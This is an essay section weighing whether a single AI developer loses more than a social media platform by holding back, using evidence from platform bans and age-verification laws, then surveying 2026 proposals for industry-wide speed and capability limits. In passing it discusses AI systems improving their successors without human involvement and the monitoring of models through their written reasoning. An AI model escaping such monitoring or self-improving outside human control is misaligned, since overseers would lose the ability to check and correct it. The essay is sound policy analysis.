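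Social media companies have had some success in making their platforms safer. Carozza and Nossel write that scandals over election interference, mental health and violence forced the companies to take safety more seriously, and that the companies' automated systems have become more accurate at removing harmful posts. Meta publishes roughly 80 pages of rules for its users. Even X, whose owner Elon Musk calls himself a free speech absolutist, removes harassment and the sexual exploitation of children. ITIF also credits the companies with learning from their mistakes.

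But companies could withdraw the safeguards they had adopted. After buying Twitter, Musk announced a new council on content moderation, then dissolved the existing one two months later. Meta has relaxed its moderation of posts on immigration and transgender identity. AI companies have also withdrawn commitments. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause from its safety policy. A developer's restraint, even if sincere at first, can therefore end when its leaders or circumstances change.

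Some voluntary schemes work better than others. CSIS describes a US government programme for sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies joined, but few shared anything useful, because admitting to a problem can bring punishment or bad publicity. US airlines had more success. They send reports of safety incidents to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, which lets everyone learn from them without naming the company involved. CSIS still concluded that the good faith of leading AI companies was no reason to rule out binding requirements.

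### How a chatbot differs from a social network

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024), by Ruth Appel, a communication researcher then at Stanford, is the most systematic examination of the comparison. It became a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Appel compared generative AI and social media on 21 features and found that they matched on 12. For example, both record what users do, learn their preferences, hide how they reach decisions and restrict some content.

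They differed on the other nine features. A chatbot is the user's conversation partner, whereas a social network connects the user to other people. A chatbot usually gives one answer and waits, but a feed never runs out. A chatbot can write programs or check calculations as well as talk. Its developer restricts harmful content before the user sees it, often without the user knowing, while a platform tends to remove a post after publication. Outside this list, Appel mentioned the difference in business models and the view that AI may be more destructive or give a country a greater geopolitical advantage.

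Appel still found the comparison useful because, for regulation, most of these differences are of degree, not kind. Both industries have to decide what content to allow, and both are accused of political bias. AI companies can copy what worked for platforms, such as giving outside researchers access to data, and avoid what didn't. Appel also thought early laws can save time later. The European Union might not have covered general-purpose models so quickly if it had not already been writing a law on other kinds of AI.

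This is a good reason to borrow methods of content moderation, which was the paper's subject. None of the 21 features concerns how companies compete, so the comparison can't show whether a developer that slows down alone will suffer more than a platform that does the same.

### Would holding back cost an AI developer more?

The answer depends on the structure of the two industries. Six differences matter most, and they don't all point the same way.

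| Feature | Restraint by one AI developer, compared with one platform |
|---|---|
| Network effects | Cheaper than for a small platform, costlier than for a dominant one |
| Ease of switching | Costlier at first, but easier to reverse |
| Cost of entry | Cheaper, because few others can take its place |
| Scarce chips | Cheaper, if the developer keeps its chips |
| Military value | Costlier |
| Sudden harm | Cheaper for a developer that fears the harm, but less sure to protect anyone |

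A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose a time limit drives away ten of a platform's 100 users, and every ten departures lead four more people to leave because their friends have gone. The platform eventually loses about 17 users. A chatbot that drives away ten users loses only those ten, because the others came for the model and not for each other. But network effects can also protect a dominant platform. Sanders and Schneier observed that it is very hard to leave Facebook if all your friends are there. Facebook can therefore impose an unpopular limit and keep most of its users, which an AI company with the same market share can't count on doing.

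AI developers do have another advantage that builds on itself, because they use their models to help develop better ones. A developer can keep doing this while it delays a product, but not if it stops its research. No social media platform faced quite the same problem, so their history is a better guide to delayed releases and stricter safeguards than to a halt in research.

Switching between chatbots is easy, since anyone can ask another one the same question in seconds. Large organisations take longer, as the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude showed. Easy switching means that a developer that holds back loses more customers in the short run, because they have little reason to wait. It also lets them come back, which helps explain how Google and Anthropic recovered after ChatGPT reached the market first. If assistants come to know their users as well as Sanders and Schneier expected, a careful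 developer will lose fewer people during a delay but find it harder to win back those who leave.

Entering the market is much more expensive in AI than in social media. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012, while training a frontier model takes a huge amount of computing power and large teams of specialists. If a careful AI developer holds back, only a few known rivals can take its place. Restraint is therefore less likely to let in an unknown newcomer, although it doesn't protect against a rival that is a month behind. High costs also bring investors who expect a return. High costs make little difference to the misuse version of the argument, because a criminal who downloads a published model doesn't have to pay for its training.

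The supply of chips limits how quickly rivals can take the place of a developer that slows down. Showing someone a feed costs very little, so a social media platform can take on a rival's users almost immediately, but a chatbot needs computing power for every answer. If 30 million people leave a careful developer and its rival has spare chips for only 10 million, the rival has to turn people away, give them slower service or raise its prices. The leader's pause also doesn't speed up a rival's research unless the rival gets chips that the leader gives up. A developer that moves its chips to safety research, as in Gan's scenario, leaves fewer for rivals than one that cancels its orders.

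Developers, and especially countries, give up more by holding back on AI than on social media because AI has military value. Governments worried about foreign propaganda on social media, but few people thought a more addictive feed would help win a war. In 2019 Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee that restraint would help the United States compete with China, because the country that did least damage to its people's attention and mental health would be more productive. In his TED talk six years later, he described countries racing to build AI for military and economic advantage. An AI developer that holds back may also have to resist its own government, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

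The last difference is that most of the harm attributed to social media builds up gradually, user by user, so a platform can protect its own users even if no other platform copies it. Suppose a platform has 40% of all users and halves the harm to each of them, but a quarter of its users leave for platforms that have changed nothing. Total harm still falls by 15%. It would rise only if the users who left moved to much more harmful platforms. So the harm step of the argument seldom holds for social media, even if the careful platform loses many users to competitors.

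Some harm from AI falls on a product's own users, such as bad medical advice and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. A catastrophe caused by a rival's model would be different, because it could kill the careful developer's customers along with everyone else. One developer's precautions would then protect people only if they reduced the total risk, which depends on the break-even calculation described earlier. But the developer's own staff would also be among the victims, so those who take the danger seriously have a selfish reason for restraint that the managers of a social network never had.

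Sudden harm also leaves less time to correct a mistake. The states could still secure time limits for teenagers on Instagram two decades after Facebook began, and those limits may help children who join next year. A law passed after an engineered pandemic could only help prevent another.

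## What happened when one platform or government restrained social media

Platforms and governments have restricted online activity often enough for researchers to measure where people went next. The most important measurement is the share of a site's lost activity that moves to its rivals. If a site loses 20 hours of use and its rivals gain 10, half of the lost use has moved, and total harm rises only if an hour on the rival sites is more than twice as harmful as an hour on the original site. If only a third of the use moves, an hour on the rival sites has to be more than three times as harmful.

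### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

Social media users face a version of the developers' dilemma. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students in 2023 how much money they would want to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main analysis covered 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. A computer would later make a random offer to one student at each university. If the offer was higher than the student's price, the student would get the full offer for staying off the app, so nobody could gain by naming a false price.

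TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave if everyone else stayed, and Instagram users wanted $47. The averages fell to $39 and $37 when the students were asked to suppose that the researchers had also asked everyone else taking part at their university to leave. Finally, the students were asked how much they valued having all participating students, including themselves, leave at once. TikTok users would have paid an average of $24 for that, and Instagram users $6.

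So the average user would have needed payment to quit alone but would have paid for everyone to quit. In *Product market traps in social media*, a summary for policymakers, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. Users who wished an app didn't exist most often said they stayed on it for fear of missing out. Students who didn't use the apps disliked them even more, and would have paid an average of $65 to get others off TikTok and $39 to get them off Instagram.

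The averages can be arranged like the payoffs in Grace's games. Let zero be the position of a student when nobody on campus uses TikTok:

| | Others leave TikTok | Others stay |
|---|---|---|
| Student leaves | $0 | −$79 |
| Student stays | $39 | −$24 |

The −$79 combines the $24 that the average user loses because TikTok exists with the $55 that leaving alone would cost. Staying is better for the student whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and Bursztyn and colleagues were inclined to read it that way too. Confidence that others will leave would not be enough to get everyone off the app, because the student would still be tempted to stay. The table is approximate because the $39 comes from a question in which the others had only been asked to leave, and some would presumably have stayed.

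The experiment probably overestimates how many people feel trapped. Students had to share their account names to take part, and only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed. Of the Instagram users who agreed, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. There was also a difference between the apps that is not visible in the averages. The median TikTok user would have paid about $10 for everyone to leave the app, while the median Instagram user would have wanted to be paid about $10.

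The researchers also never carried out a mass departure, because they had made it conditional on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and never reached that number. Students in the Instagram group had put the chance of the departure happening at about 45%. Students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them, so the answers about social media did not just reflect a general dislike of technology companies.

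A student who leaves TikTok alone ends up worse off, as the position step of the argument predicts, but doesn't cause anyone else to use it more. If anything, the departure slightly reduces the pressure on friends to stay. Restraint can therefore hurt the person who shows it without harming others. An AI developer that says it would lose too much by slowing down alone has shown only that slowing down would hurt the developer itself.

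People who leave one platform may also spend that time on another. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by paying a randomly chosen group of Americans to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. The group also spent less time on other social media, and more time watching television and seeing friends and family. TikTok was still new in the United States then, so people who left Facebook today might be more tempted to switch to another platform.

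### Facebook gives up 50 million hours a day

Facebook is the best-known example of a large platform accepting less use. On 31 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that showing fewer viral videos had reduced time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That was roughly 5% of the total, or about two minutes a day per daily user.

The fall of 50 million hours came from the earlier cut in viral videos, though people often attribute it to a change Zuckerberg announced on 11 January. He said then that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over posts from businesses and the media. He expected that change to reduce time spent too, and Facebook's shares fell 4.5% the next day.

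Facebook's revenue still grew by 37% in 2018. Its advertising business was expanding so quickly that it could lose 5% of the time users spent on it and keep its market position. Facebook did not report how many of the lost hours went to YouTube or other rivals, so nobody can calculate what share they gained.

The feed change was a poor example of restraint in any case. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents copied by former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook made the change partly to revive comments and other interactions, which had been falling in 2017. The feed began giving extra weight to posts that people commented on and shared, which turned out to include a lot of angry ones. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more negative to suit the new ranking.

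Internal documents also show how the company weighed possible fixes against use:

- In 2020 staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the system expected people to reshare widely. The company did this for health and political topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would significantly reduce the company's measure of interactions.
- Facebook tested a system that pushed down posts its users would probably consider "bad for the world". The New York Times reported in November 2020 that people saw fewer such posts but opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version.
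- The ranking had once counted an angry-face reaction as worth five likes. In September 2020 Facebook cut its value to zero. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and violence, and were just as active as before.

The system for pushing down harmful posts reduced people's use of Facebook, but the change to the angry face apparently did not. A short test can also overstate how much use will fall. Analysts at Meta wrote in 2022 that when Facebook sent people fewer notifications, they visited less at first, but after about a year both their satisfaction and their use of the app had risen. Haugen chose many of these documents to support a complaint against the company, so they may not be typical, but they do show that managers sometimes rejected a safer design because people would use the product less. In these examples the managers were looking at Facebook's own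 figures, and it is unclear from the accounts whether they expected a less careful rival to gain.

### TikTok and its imitators

An algorithm fills TikTok's feed with short videos, mostly from strangers. Rivals quickly copied the design. Instagram launched Reels in the United States in August 2020, Snapchat followed with Spotlight in November, and YouTube brought Shorts to American users in 2021.

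In February 2022 Meta reported that Facebook's daily users had fallen for the first time, and Zuckerberg named TikTok as a serious competitor. Meta's shares fell 26% in a day, although the company had also warned that Apple's new privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion that year. By July, recommended posts from accounts that people did not follow made up about 15% of the Facebook feed, and Zuckerberg planned to more than double that share. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected a monopoly case against Meta, finding that looking at friends' posts made up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram.

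Four years after Facebook cut viral videos and promised more conversations between friends, it was filling its feed with videos from strangers. This is the clearest sign from social media that a competitor can weaken a platform's restraint. But Facebook had other reasons to change, including the income from video advertising. Instagram and YouTube, which had not been holding back short videos for their users' sake, copied a successful product, as companies do in most industries.

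Users also move when a government removes a platform. India banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had about 200 million users there, and Instagram introduced Reels in India nine days later. According to Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), when Americans expected to lose TikTok in January 2025, more than 3 million moved to Chinese alternatives such as RedNote within two days, but the move was brief.

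### Communities that Reddit pushed out

Critics of bans on extreme groups make an argument much like the one against slowing down AI. They say that a group thrown out of a large platform with rules will regroup somewhere without rules and become more dangerous. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues tested this claim in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), which studied two communities from the discussion site Reddit. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, which Reddit banned in November 2017. Each community's leaders set up a replacement website and told members to move there.

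The researchers collected more than 6 million posts by 138,000 users, covering the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one trend line to the daily figures before the move and another to those after it, and measured the jump between the two. They left out the 15 days on either side of each move.

| Change after the move | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | down 55% | down 73% |
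| Posts per active user | up 31% | up 123% |
| Share of toxic posts, among those naming the group's usual targets | up 42% | no clear change |

The number of newcomers also fell. Posts per user rose because the most active members were the most likely to move, yet individual members typically posted less after moving. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked people who had kept the same username, and found that a typical member posted about 43% less among the 8,651 from The_Donald and 31% less among the 286 from Incels.

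The members' language did get worse. Among those researchers could follow, angry, sexual and swear words became 8% more common in The_Donald and 10% more common in Incels. Software also rated more of The_Donald members' posts as toxic than before.

If the 42% rise applied to all posts on the new Trump site, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about 36%, because people posted so much less. By that measure the ban reduced total harm, but a count of posts may be the wrong measure. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that nobody knows whether half as many posts, each 10% more toxic, would be an improvement. The congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol found that people had discussed plans for violence on the replacement site beforehand. They might have done the same on Reddit, but more people would have seen the posts there and moderators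 could have removed them.

The researchers followed each community to only one new address. Some members of r/Incels moved to another Reddit forum, so the true fall in activity was smaller than the measured fall. The killing of George Floyd in May 2020 also brought a surge of posts to the Trump site, though the main results held when the researchers left out that period.

### When Parler went offline

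Parler, a lightly moderated social network popular with the American right, lost its web hosting after the Capitol attack and went offline on 11 January 2021. *Deplatforming Did Not Decrease Parler Users' Activity on Fringe Social Media* (2023), by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, used browsing records from about 113,000 Americans to study the effect. While Parler was down, its active users became more likely to visit similar sites such as Gab and Rumble on a given day, by 11 percentage points on computers and 16 on phones. Their overall use of fringe social media did not fall.

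The two results probably differ because the users had different alternatives. Parler's users could choose from several established sites with similar people and rules, while the Reddit communities had to start again at an address that nobody would come across by chance. Complete displacement didn't necessarily make things worse, though, because Parler was already one of the less careful platforms and its users moved to similar ones.

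Mainstream platforms' bans on individual users are a closer match to the worry about careless rivals. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Shiza Ali and colleagues (2021) followed users suspended from Twitter and Reddit who also had Gab accounts. These users became more active and more toxic on Gab, but their potential audience there was smaller. Whether that is better depends on whether the main danger was that they would persuade others or that they would become more extreme themselves.

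### Laws that one website obeyed and another ignored

The best measurements of displacement come from pornography websites. Since 2023, many American states have required these sites to check visitors' ages, and one large site complied while a very similar one did not. This allows an unusually clean test of the situation a careful AI developer fears, in which it accepts a restriction and its closest rival does not. Pornography sites differ from social media in that people don't visit them to see what their friends are doing, so a user who leaves alone faces no social penalty.

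Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana, the first state to pass such a law. In most of the others it blocked all visitors instead. XVideos, whose owner is in the Czech Republic, changed nothing. Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states with such laws against searches in a "synthetic" version of those states, a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the laws. They had registered their predictions in advance. The results, in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, cover the three months after each law took effect:

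- Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%.
- Searches for XVideos rose by 48%.
- Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a visitor appear to be in another state, rose by 24%.

A little under a third of Pornhub's lost searches moved to XVideos. The first two figures are similar in size, but Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. If people had searched for Pornhub 300 times for every 100 searches for XVideos, the numbers after the law would be about 147 and 148. Pornhub would have lost 153 searches and XVideos would have gained 48. Pornhub still went from a large lead to roughly level with XVideos within three months.

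Lang and colleagues reran the analysis in many ways, producing 3,200 estimates, and nearly all of those for the two websites pointed in the same direction. But the data covered searches rather than visits and did not include ages, so nobody can tell from them whether the laws kept children away. Google also infers a person's location from their internet connection, so someone in Texas using a VPN may appear to be in another state, which makes the fall in searches seem larger than it was.

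*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* avoids that problem. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) had records of the websites that about 550,000 Americans visited between 2022 and 2024, with software on each person's own device doing the recording, so using a VPN did not hide a visit. They compared states where Pornhub had shut off access with states where it had not. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest pornography sites before the restrictions:

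- 50 were on sites that never complied, and so could continue as before.
- 30 continued on the complying sites, mostly through VPNs.
- 10 moved from complying to non-complying sites.
- 10 stopped.

The complying sites thus lost 20 of their 50 hours, and half of the lost hours went to sites that ignored the law, a larger share than the searches suggested. By the calculation at the start, total harm rose only if an hour on the non-complying sites was more than twice as harmful as an hour on the complying ones. People who moved went almost entirely to the two largest non-complying sites. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to the more than 200,000 smaller ones they could observe, which is evidence against the fear that restrictions drive people to the most obscure and dangerous sites.

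This study included only adults, although the laws aim to protect children. Adults under 25 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, mainly because more of them used VPNs, but households with children cut back more than those without. The software also missed private browsing, which is presumably common on such sites.

In these cases a law imposed the restriction, but Pornhub had earlier restricted itself. In December 2020, after a New York Times article about videos of child abuse on the site, Pornhub removed every video posted by an unverified uploader. Brown and colleagues cite research by Madio and others showing that visitors then moved to competing sites. Pornhub lost ground by acting more carefully than its rivals. But the change in traffic is a poor measure of the change in harm, because a victim benefits when their video is removed from the world's largest pornography site, even if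 every viewer goes elsewhere.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to stop children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. The law covers the largest companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, so none of them has to act alone. In principle, this prevents a less careful company from gaining an advantage when its rivals show restraint. It also lets children leave without being cut off from friends who stay, because their friends have to leave too.

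A survey of more than 4,000 people by Australia's regulator, eSafety, found that more than eight in ten children were still using social media three months after the ban began. The share with an account had fallen from 52% to 42%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). More children use social media than have accounts because the law bans accounts, not viewing, and children can watch many videos without logging in or by using a parent's account. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) reports that weak age checks had let most under-16s keep their accounts.

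Other surveys gave similar results. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, questioned 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15 in March. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 60% of those who had held accounts before the ban could still use at least one, and that about two-thirds of young users said the platforms had taken "no action" against existing accounts. In June, *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the share still using social media at 85% and reported that the government wanted tougher enforcement.

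Bursztyn also studied the ban with a different group of colleagues. They surveyed about 970 teenagers in March and April and found that 27% of those aged 14 and 15 were complying, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. When they surveyed 792 teenagers in June, compliance was about 6%. Just over half of the second group had also taken part in the first survey, so some of the drop may reflect who answered, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

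*Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), attributes this to too few teenagers leaving at the start. On average, teenagers said they would comply only if about two in three of their peers did. The actual share was 27%, which was too low for most of those who had left, so they had reason to come back. Other teenagers also thought that those who obeyed the ban were less popular. *Why Bans Fail*, a policy brief from the research group ECONtribute (2026), adds that those who complied found it harder to keep up with friends and were more bored.

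The Australian answers describe a trust game, in which people are willing to hold back if enough others do, whereas the American students' prices suggested a prisoner's dilemma. The Australian answers are weaker evidence, because people can say they would leave if their friends did without having to do it. If they are accurate, though, the ban might have lasted if it had got most children off the platforms at the start, rather than only a quarter of them.

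There is much less evidence on moves to other apps. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reported that the research company Pureprofile found 78% of under-16s were still on the banned platforms and some were switching to YouTube Kids and Discord. YouTube Kids is more restricted than YouTube, whereas Discord is a chat service where much of the conversation is private. Pureprofile's summary doesn't include how many children moved or how long they spent there. Pureprofile also found that only 31% had ever had their face scanned to estimate their age, and that nearly half of those had passed as 16 or older.

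The ban has had so little effect mainly because the companies it covers left most accounts open and most children wanted to stay, rather than because of careless rivals. Whether the ban has reduced harm is unknown, since these surveys measured use and not children's health. The fall of ten percentage points in account ownership may have helped some children, but those who left while their friends stayed may be worse off for a while.

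### How much moved, and what that means for AI

| Case | How much of the lost activity moved | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| People paid to leave Facebook, 2018 | None to other social media | No sign of a rise |
| Facebook's cut in viral videos, 2017 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reddit's two communities | About 45% and 27% of posts, to one site each | Probably fell, unless the smaller groups were much more dangerous |
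| Parler offline, 2021 | Roughly all | Little change |
| Age checks on pornography sites | A third of searches, half of hours | Fell, unless the other sites were two to three times as harmful |
| Australia's ban, 2025–26 | Unknown, but most children never left | Unknown |

People who argue against slowing down AI are right that some users will go to a less careful rival. But in the social media cases, the share who switched ranged from none to nearly all, and it was highest where a close substitute was already available, as it is for customers of the leading AI companies. If one of these companies withdrew its chatbot, its losses to rivals would probably be closer to Parler's than to those of Reddit's communities. If it only added a safeguard, it might lose very few customers, as when Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions.

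People may also get around a restriction without leaving the product, as the VPN users did. AI companies already have this problem. Anthropic says that Chinese companies reached Claude through resellers. The careful developer then keeps its users but loses some control over them.

All these studies measured where users went, and none measured whether a rival's technology improved, so they provide very little evidence about a pause in research.

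Total hours of use are also a poor measure of the risk of a catastrophe, because one group with a dangerous model could cause one. The closest case here to that risk is The_Donald, where fewer people posted but those who remained became more hostile, and counting posts could not show whether the public was safer.

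## Proposals to slow every developer at once

The last step of the argument against slowing down is that developers cannot all slow down together. Within the United States they could, because Congress can make every company follow the same rules. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft now want limits on frontier AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). But Congress has not passed such a law, and covering Chinese companies too would require an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, which distrust each other.

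### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Hardly anyone from SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed.

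The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not propose a speed or say who should decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, and did not want a pause.

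The letter is better evidence of what senior researchers think than of opinion across the companies. One count, reproduced by thezvi, found that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not purely a staff protest against management.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. The blogger thezvi replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all sign.

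### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
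- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than a pause, and it could make later restraint easier for rivals to see.

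In November Amodei turned to legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out the five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that puts the public at unacceptable risk.
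3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggested that the speed limit start as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He argued that self-regulation would not be enough, because the "defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved safely.

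### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. In it, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

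In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November he proposed that developers stop at a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to the current method, which relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes down.

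Amodei's waiting period limits speed, whereas OpenAI's proposal limits capability. A law that halved every company's speed would keep the leader ahead, but a ceiling on capability that applied to every company would let followers catch up while the leader waits. A leading company therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a speed limit. A ceiling that bound only American companies would also let Chinese developers catch up.

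### A limit that companies can't easily game

OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. If that chance rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear when the logarithm of OpenAI's score reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

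Companies' scores on this measure are not directly comparable, because their models divide text into pieces called tokens in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models each give the same passage an overall chance of one in 4,096, a model that splits it into six tokens has a perplexity of 4 per token, and one that splits it into twelve has a perplexity of 2. The second would appear much closer to the limit, although both predict the passage equally well. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard.

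Deliberate gaming is a more serious problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily make its model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities the developer cared about. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that companies could game the measure. Kaplan added that it misses much of what makes a model capable because it covers only pretraining. A limit on pretraining would push companies to shift effort to reinforcement learning. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures.

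Those figures included three unreleased Anthropic models. The newest, from November, was significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curves in a rare move, revealing three powerful internal models"), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A rule that covered only public releases would miss such models, even though companies can use them to speed up research.

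Computing power is easier to count than capability, but a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. 机器之心 also reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and often far fewer. California's law on frontier models, in force since January, uses 10^26 operations as its threshold. The law also counts operations used in later adjustments to a model, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

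A waiting period needs a threshold too, because it would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. Suppose this means a gain of at least five points on some index. A company could build three models in a row, each four points better than the last, and gain 12 points without waiting. Regulators could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

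Stein-Perlman and Lifland would both rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than limit finished models. A limit on models would still let companies improve their methods, which a rival could steal. But under a research cap, inspectors would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research and which as safety research, and many are useful for both.

### Competition law

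Rival companies can't simply agree to slow down, because American competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, expected a slowdown to raise "a host of" such problems. Amodei also warned that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law if AI companies agree among themselves to delay their models. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous.

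A company can avoid the competition-law problem by setting its own limit without agreeing it with rivals, as Kaplan understood Pachocki to be proposing, but it has no assurance that they will keep to theirs. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can approve a voluntary agreement and give the companies that join it a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. A law imposing the same waiting period on everyone would need no exemption from competition law, because the companies would not be agreeing to anything.

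### Checking that rivals comply

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether the company is using an unreleased model for research. A waiting period would therefore depend on the embedded evaluators, who could check records of which models researchers used and for what. They would need to be independent of the company they inspect and free to report what they find. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has questioned the independence of METR, one of the best-known candidates for the job.

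Governments that don't trust each other would need checks that rely less on companies' cooperation. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one such system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to check whether the snapshots matched. Governments would also track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could secretly build a large data centre.

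This would work best for very large training runs. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, running at 40% of their top speed. With chips five times as fast, it would take fewer than 6,000. If a frontier model needs far less computing power than that, as McCandlish's remark implies, a government could hide the work more easily. Small experiments that lead to better methods would be even harder to detect.

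Such inspections would not have to be perfect in a trust game, but the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed the danger of having none.

### What is in force

Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers all AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Auditors could later help enforce a slowdown, but neither deadline requires a company to slow down.

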